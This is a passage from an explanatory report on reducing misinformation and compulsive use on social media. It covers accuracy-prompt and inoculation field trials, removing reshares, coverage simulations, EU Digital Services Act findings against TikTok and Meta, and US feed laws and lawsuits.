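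Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, tested how such reminders affect real sharing. In early 2023, researchers at Meta randomly chose half of a group of 33 million American Facebook users and replaced a few of their advertisements with accuracy prompts, about three per person over three weeks. Academics ran similar campaigns on Twitter in 2021 and 2022, showing people about three prompts a day for eight to 22 days. They used 50 different videos so that people wouldn't tune the prompts out.

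| Test | People | Change in sharing of misinformation or low-quality content |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, first hour after a prompt | Had shared misinformation in the past week | −2.6% |
| Facebook, all three weeks | Same | No detectable change |
| Twitter, whole campaign | 75,763 active users who had recently shared such content | −3.7% |
| Twitter, whole campaign | Those among them who saw at least one prompt | −6.3% (estimate) |
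| Twitter, whole campaign | 81,290 users who had not shared it recently | No detectable change |

The Facebook figures measure the chance that someone shared any misinformation, while the Twitter figures measure how many low-quality posts or protest hashtags people retweeted.

Other sharing did not fall detectably on either platform, so the prompts seem to add friction selectively, as the branching example requires. The Twitter evidence for this is mixed, because the *proportion* of low-quality tweets did not change significantly. The effect on Facebook was also short-lived. It is unclear how long the effect of one prompt lasts, but a few prompts a week were evidently not enough to sustain it.

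Small reductions could still add up. If each share leads to 0.9 more, cutting resharing by 6.3% shortens the average chain from 10 sharers to 6.4, and cutting it by 2.6% shortens it to 8.1. Lin and colleagues also expect effects to build up across a network. But the calculation requires everyone in the chain to have seen a prompt recently, and users could scroll straight past these. Lin thinks that prompts designed to reach more people for longer could do much better, according to Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*

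Two more recent trials on X were less encouraging. They tested "inoculation", which teaches people to recognise manipulation before they meet it. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, targeted 967,640 users with advertisements containing either a video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated one. Users targeted with the manipulation video did not share less from unreliable sources, although the researchers had expected them to. This is probably because too few of them took in the video, so the trials can't show whether watching it would have helped.

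Roozenbeek and colleagues also found that counting shares over one hour, six hours or a day sometimes gave statistically significant effects in opposite directions. This is a reason to be cautious about the Facebook result, which appeared in the first hour but not over three weeks. The Twitter campaigns are better evidence on this point, since researchers measured sharing every day and found no sign that the effect faded.

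Advertisements may be a weak way to deliver such messages. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025) showed advertisements to X users who followed accounts that spread health misinformation, in an experiment with 28,582 people. One version, which urged people to follow a well-known health institution, drew significantly more clicks than the others, but the campaign didn't change whom people followed. On Instagram, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) found in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* that inoculated users were more likely to click on a link to learn more. Clicks suggest interest, but neither clicking a link nor following an institution shows that people share less misinformation.

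Warning labels are more selective, because they appear only on posts that someone has judged false. Glauser describes a survey experiment with more than 14,000 Americans in which labels reduced the sharing of false headlines by roughly 25%. A cut of that size ends the chain in the branching example, but the effect would probably be smaller on a real platform, as it was for accuracy prompts. Labels also bring back the need for someone to judge each post, and Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its partnership with professional fact-checkers.

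### Friction that teaches

Jahn and colleagues used a simulation to test whether friction could improve quality by teaching people. Their artificial users either post something new or reshare a post from their feed, usually one of the more engaging ones. Prompts randomly stop some of these reshares. Users who see a prompt may learn from it, and those who do choose what to reshare by its quality from then on.

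Friction without learning reduced the number of posts but didn't change their average quality. With learning, a 10% chance of being stopped raised average quality by more than a third, provided everyone who saw a prompt learned from it. More friction brought no further gain, because people who are stopped from sharing can't use what they have learned.

The first result follows from the simulation's design, which made quality independent of how engaging a post was. False posts therefore could not have longer chains, and friction could not favour good ones. The second result depends on people remembering the lesson the next time they share. In the Facebook trial, any effect of one prompt seems to have been too brief to detect over three weeks. Jahn and colleagues suggest short quizzes about the platform's rules, since people might remember the lesson better if they have to recall the answers,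 and outline a field experiment to test this. A Norwegian public broadcaster has used similar quizzes in its comment section to check whether readers had understood the article.

### A Facebook feed without reshares

A platform could stop showing reshares instead of slowing them. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, part of the 2020 election project with Meta that also produced the chronological-feed experiment. For three months, they removed all reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of randomly chosen Americans who had agreed to take part. Reshares make up an estimated quarter of the posts people see on Facebook, according to R Street.

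| Outcome | Effect of removing reshares |
|---|---|
| Political news in the feed | Substantially less |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | Less |
| Clicks and reactions overall | Fewer |
| Clicks on partisan news | Fewer |
| Knowledge of the news | Lower |
| Political beliefs and opinions | No detectable change |

Removing reshares meant people saw less unreliable political news, but they also saw less accurate news and knew less about what was happening. This is a drawback of friction that treats all posts alike. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* reports a clear fall in knowledge among the participants, with some uncertainty about whether it would be the same for all Facebook users. Clicks and reactions also fell, which gives a company a reason not to adopt the change.

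The lack of any detectable effect on opinions fits the project's other experiments, which also changed only individual feeds. Participants stopped seeing reshares, but their friends kept sharing posts with everyone else, so chains of reshares across Facebook were almost as long as before. The experiment therefore doesn't test the effect of reducing spread, which is what friction is meant to do.

### How many people need to have the friction?

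In the first branching example, friction on everyone cut the number of new shares per share from 1.2 to 0.9. If only a fraction *c* of users have it, and they are spread evenly through the network, the figure is

1.2 × (1 − 0.25 × c)

| Users with the friction | New shares per share | Average chain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.17 | Can grow without limit |
| 50% | 1.05 | Can grow without limit |
| 75% | 0.975 | 40 sharers |
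| 100% | 0.90 | 10 sharers |

Sharing chains can keep growing until two-thirds of users have the friction. A trial on a small group would therefore miss most of the benefit, as would an optional setting that few people switched on.

Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, estimated the effects of coverage using real data. They fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, with separate parts for what users see and whether they retweet it. They then simulated three measures, each covering 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of users. The model's monthly figures tracked the real ones closely for the number of retweets (a correlation of 0.86) and less closely for segregation (0.61), which is the extent to which accounts divide into groups with separate audiences.

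| Measure, with everyone covered | Retweets per user per month | Variety of accounts retweeted | Segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompts | −0.3 | −0.0002 | No clear change |
| Inoculation videos | −1.6 | −0.001 | No clear change |
| Chronological feed | −1.5 | +0.012 | −0.11 |

Variety and segregation are both measured as indices. The chronological feed reduced segregation in 86% of simulations when only a tenth of users had it, and in all of them when everyone did. Prompts and videos left segregation unchanged, however many users received them. Pisani and colleagues conclude that, on these measures, changing what people see improves the structure of a debate more than changing how they respond. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite even, because the prompts and videos applied only to content from untrustworthy sources, while the chronological feed applied to all content.

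The study is less informative about misinformation. It measures how attention is divided between accounts, which might not change even if prompts stopped many false posts. The simulated prompts also reduced the retweeting of such content by 10%, a figure taken from surveys and well above what the field trials found. Most importantly, the simulation bases what each user sees on the previous month's real retweets, so when one simulated user shares less, nobody else sees less. The model therefore leaves out the chain reaction through which small frictions could have large effects.

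Both calculations assume that the users who face friction are chosen at random, which would rarely be true in practice. If a platform lets people switch prompts off, those who share the most are probably the most likely to do so, because they see the prompts most often. Two-thirds of users could then still have prompts while most sharing happened without them.

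## What do regulators and courts now demand of feeds?

Few people use optional controls, and companies have little reason to adopt changes that reduce engagement. Regulators and courts are now trying to force them to change. In the European Union, the European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest platforms, and in 2026 it accused TikTok and Meta of breaking it. In the United States, most of the pressure comes from state laws and lawsuits.

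### Three findings against TikTok and Meta

Article 34 of the DSA requires platforms to assess risks, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps against those risks. In each of its three findings, the Commission accused the company of failing to do either properly.

| Date (2026) | Platform | What the Commission objects to | Changes it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
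| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations | Disable features such as infinite scroll "over time", add effective breaks (including at night), adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | The same features | Turn autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender less engagement-oriented |
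| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image | Recommend what users explicitly ask for, and rely less on signals such as viewing time |

All three findings are preliminary, meaning the Commission has set out its case but not decided it. The company can read the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission still believes the company broke the law, it can issue a decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

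The Commission based its two findings on addictive design on the companies' risk reports and internal data, published research, and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Both signs are sensible to look for, since Yang and colleagues found more night-time use and more frequent opening among the users most likely to be addicted. But those users' sessions were hardly longer than other users', which fits less well with the Commission's emphasis on infinite scroll.

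The Commission also says that these features put the brain into "autopilot mode". Its public summaries give no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much compulsive use it attributes to any one feature. It has firmer support for its criticism that TikTok's time-management tools are too easy to dismiss, which fits the tiny effect of the 60-minute limit described in Kentucky's lawsuit. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes the same criticism of Meta's tools, including those that Meta turns on by default for teenagers. It adds that parental controls work only for parents with enough time and technical skill.

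TikTok and Meta both reject the findings. A TikTok spokesperson called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. Taha (2026) reported Meta's rejection in *EU threatens Meta with hefty fine over 'addictive design'*.

### Harm from permitted videos

The November finding deals more directly with the ranking itself. In Martin (2026), *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials call it the first time EU regulators have directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. The officials chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because they were concerned that hundreds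 of such videos in a row might do harm even if a single one did not.

The Commission says TikTok's own remedies don't work. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, tapping "not interested" stops working after a while, and the software meant to vary the videos is ineffective. Officials are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which is understandable but also prevents independent researchers from checking the results. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted how the platform works, according to Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*.

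TikTok's 2025 risk report gives some support to the Commission's complaint about risk assessment. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) mainly argues that the company's evidence measures the wrong thing. TikTok gave a whole category of "online engagement risks" a single rating, which it lowered from medium-high to medium after taking its safeguards into account. To support the lower rating, it pointed to its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the software for varying the feed deals with videos that TikTok allows, and removing forbidden ones doesn't show whether someone still gets five permitted videos in a row on the same theme. A better test would measure how often such runs occur, and how long they last, with and without the software.

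### Is the legal basis strong enough?

Julian Morgan doubts that the findings on addictive design would survive in court. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), he argues that authorities may punish a company for breaking a rule only if the rule was clear enough for the company to know what it required. The DSA doesn't define addictive design or mention autoplay or infinite scroll. A company told to "assess and mitigate" risks to well-being could not easily have worked out that it had to turn autoplay off by default.

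The Commission could have published guidelines on addictive design before taking action, as Article 35 of the DSA allows. In July 2025 it published similar guidance on protecting minors, which runs to more than 60 pages (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). That guidance covers recommender systems, but it interprets a different article, which applies only to minors.

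Morgan's objection is stronger against the remedies than against the complaint about risk assessment. The DSA's introductory recitals mention interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addiction, and Article 35 lists changes to design and recommender systems among the possible remedies. Companies therefore had fair warning to study the problem. A court could uphold a finding that TikTok ignored night-time use without accepting that the DSA requires an end to infinite scroll. Another Verfassungsblog (2026) article, from March, suggested more hopefully that the TikTok case might greatly improve users' well-being.

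The Commission took about 17 months to get from preliminary findings to a decision in its case against X, which led to the first DSA fine. At that pace, decisions in the three feed cases would come in July 2027, December 2027 and April 2028, and appeals could add years. Morgan suspects that the Commission mainly wants bargaining power. Meta could offer to redesign its apps, and the Commission could make that commitment binding without proving that the DSA required it. Users might then get better feeds sooner, but the public would have little say in the negotiations, and the legal question would remain open.

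### Two proposals for new European law

The Commission has also proposed two laws that explicitly mention addictive design, the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, but neither is in force yet. According to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, the term had not appeared before in the operative text of EU legislation.

The Commission published the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The act would start to apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases that affect much of the EU. It covers all businesses that deal with consumers, not just large platforms. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony,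 Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act also makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. Consumer law can therefore apply to an app that people spend time on without paying.

Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for using an app many days in a row, and some interactions with AI. It mainly requires companies to let people switch these features off. The Commission considered but rejected requiring them to be off by default for everyone, partly because that might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights compares the result to cookie banners, which left people to protect themselves through tedious choices. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive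 design preferred to opt in to such features, though people who answer consultations aren't typical. The adviser's objection also fits what happened with hidden like counts at Meta, where very few people changed the default. If 2% of users turned off infinite scroll and autoplay and then used an app a fifth less, its total use would fall by only 0.4%.

The Commission is therefore asking more of Meta under the existing law than it proposes to ask of companies in general under the new one. It can defend the difference because the DSA places heavier duties on the largest platforms. Meta's lawyers will probably still ask why a new article is needed to require an off switch if the DSA already requires these features to be off. Domínguez de Olazábal worries instead that companies will use the switch to defend manipulative designs.

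The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September, deals with ranking more directly. LaCasse writes in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that it would bar children under 13 from creating social media accounts and restrict access for those under 15. Martin reports that it would also prohibit platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals to recommend content to children. In the earlier example of the angry rumour and the careful explainer, a platform that gave quality a weight of 0.01 would no longer rely solely on engagement, but would still put the rumour first.

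### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said the apps' design had made her dependent on them and damaged her mental health. Half the award was compensation and half was punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million. K.G.M. had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta and YouTube appealed in July.

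K.G.M.'s lawyers built the case around design because American law makes it very hard to sue a platform over what its users post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of other people's posts. The First Amendment also protects many decisions about what to publish. The lawyers therefore argued that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications were negligently designed, regardless of what users posted.

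The companies reply that the features can't be separated from the posts. Without posts, nobody would scroll for hours, so they argue that a claim about scrolling is really a claim about content, which Section 230 blocks. They also argue that arranging and recommending posts is a form of speech. The second defence can weaken the first. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, and that Section 230 therefore didn't protect the company from a lawsuit over them. The Los Angeles case avoids some of this dispute by focusing on features outside the ranking. But the companies are right that a feature's effect depends partly on the posts, and an appeal court could decide that the trial didn't separate the two clearly enough.

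Meta's lawyers blamed K.G.M.'s difficult family life for her problems, and argued that no single app could explain a teenager's mental health. To establish causation, California law requires only that a defendant's negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, so a jury can accept that family trouble contributed and still hold a platform responsible. Jurors also judge one person's history on the balance of probabilities, so the verdict is not evidence that these features harm teenagers in general. Researchers struggle to attribute harm to a feature even when they study thousands of people. The verdict matters because thousands of similar claims are waiting, and awards of this size to another 1,000 people would cost $6 billion.

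### New York and California restrict feeds for minors

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that forbid platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Broadly, both laws count a feed as addictive if it selects or orders posts using information about the user or the user's device, regardless of the feed's effect on users. They exempt posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow and things the user has searched for, so a newest-first feed of followed accounts is allowed.

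New York's law also restricts notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the detailed rules, which came out in draft in September 2025. California's law initially applied only when a company knew that a user was a minor. From 1 January 2027, it requires companies to reasonably establish that a user is an adult before showing them a personalised feed without parental consent.

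NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law as a violation of free speech. A federal judge blocked its limits on notifications in December 2024 but let the restrictions on feeds stand. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, largely agreed about the feeds. It reasoned that whether a feed counts as expression depends on how its algorithm works, so NetChoice could not have the restriction struck down for every platform at once. But the court blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. Meta, Google and TikTok filed separate lawsuits over their own feeds in November 2025.

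These cases could give platforms a legal reason to favour quality. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a feed that applies a platform's own content standards as protected expression. It left open whether a feed that responds only to what users do is also protected. A platform that demotes insults and clickbait therefore has a stronger free speech claim than one that ranks purely by predicted clicks. But the same claim could help the platform defeat a law meant to protect teenagers from compulsive use.

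### Banning or switching off features

Stopping autoplay or interrupting an endless scroll can directly reduce the time people spend, but it doesn't change the value function that ranks the videos. Someone might watch the same videos for 40 minutes instead of an hour.

Judging a platform by minutes of use could mislead regulators, because better posts can make people stay longer and a platform could reduce use by making its feed duller. Measures of unwanted use, such as regret or repeated failures to stop, would reduce this problem. Officials can easily check whether a platform has complied with a ban on a single feature, such as autoplay, but they still need evidence that the ban helps.

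### Requiring a feed without personalisation

The DSA already requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of their feed that isn't based on profiling. A newest-first feed reduces use somewhat, but has mixed effects on quality. Few people use it when it's optional, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that some of those who try it switch back. The New York and California laws avoid this problem for minors by making the restricted feed the default.

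However, their definition of an addictive feed allows some rankings that could lower quality and restricts some that could raise it. On a plain reading, a platform could show everyone the most reshared posts, because that feed doesn't use information about the individual viewer, even though ranking by popularity can favour extreme posts or make success a matter of luck. It could also rank posts by a single quality score or by a bridging score like the one behind Community Notes. But it could not use a teenager's past behaviour to predict which videos they would later call a waste of time. The law treats this prediction like a prediction of clicks, although predicting regret might reduce compulsive use and predicting clicks might increase it.

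### Disclosure and long holdouts

In *Better Feeds: Algorithms That Put People First* (March 2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute asks policymakers to make platforms disclose how their recommender systems work, give users meaningful choices and protective defaults, and publish independently audited assessments of long-term effects. It doesn't recommend a particular ranking. The disclosures would cover the data and weights used in ranking and the measures by which a company judges success. Those measures matter because, as the institute points out, companies often tie employees' bonuses and promotions to engagement. An engineer may then have good reason to reject a change that would help users but reduce engagement.

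To assess long-term effects, companies would keep some users, called a holdout, on an older version of the feed for at least a year. This would help them judge changes meant to improve quality, because the benefits of demoting clickbait can take months to appear. It would also make small average harms easier to detect. In the earlier example of a feature that seriously harms 3% of users, the test needed 70,000 people in each of two equal groups. If everyone outside the holdout is used as the comparison group, and enough of them answer the same survey, the test would need only about 35,000 responses from the holdout. A platform with 20 million users could get these by holding back 1% of them, if just under a fifth of that group responded.

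The effect of a reporting law on compulsive use depends on what the company measures. If the law required companies to report only retention, the most habit-forming feed could be rated the best. The institute itself warns against treating even long-term engagement as a substitute for value to users.

Holdouts also raise an ethical problem. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had a control group of about 10% of its users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him. A sensible law would treat withholding protections differently from withholding features designed to increase use. It could require independent reviewers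 to approve tests of protections, keep them short, and end them early if the results showed a clear benefit.

### Making companies pay for harm

Liability doesn't require legislators to choose the right design in advance. Companies know their products best, and the prospect of large awards gives them a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent harm. But plaintiffs in the United States have to avoid basing their claims on content, so lawsuits are more likely to change notifications and time limits than the ranking of misleading or hateful posts. Settlements so far seem to fit this pattern. Meta's proposed settlement over American teenagers deals with time limits and late-night use, and Commission officials told Martin that TikTok's settlement in Alabama covered recommendations in less depth than their own case does.

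The threat of lawsuits may also discourage research. TikTok measured the effect of its 60-minute limit, and Kentucky is now using the result against it, so another company might decide it is safer not to run such a test. Liability therefore works against the aims of *Better Feeds* unless the law also requires the tests. Dittmer, who writes about Amnesty International's research on TikTok, wants regulators to go further and set binding design standards that companies must prove they meet. Regulators would then not have to show harm platform by platform. The choice of standard would also matter more, because a company told to prove that its feed is safe needs to know whether that means fewer minutes, fewer regretted minutes or better posts.
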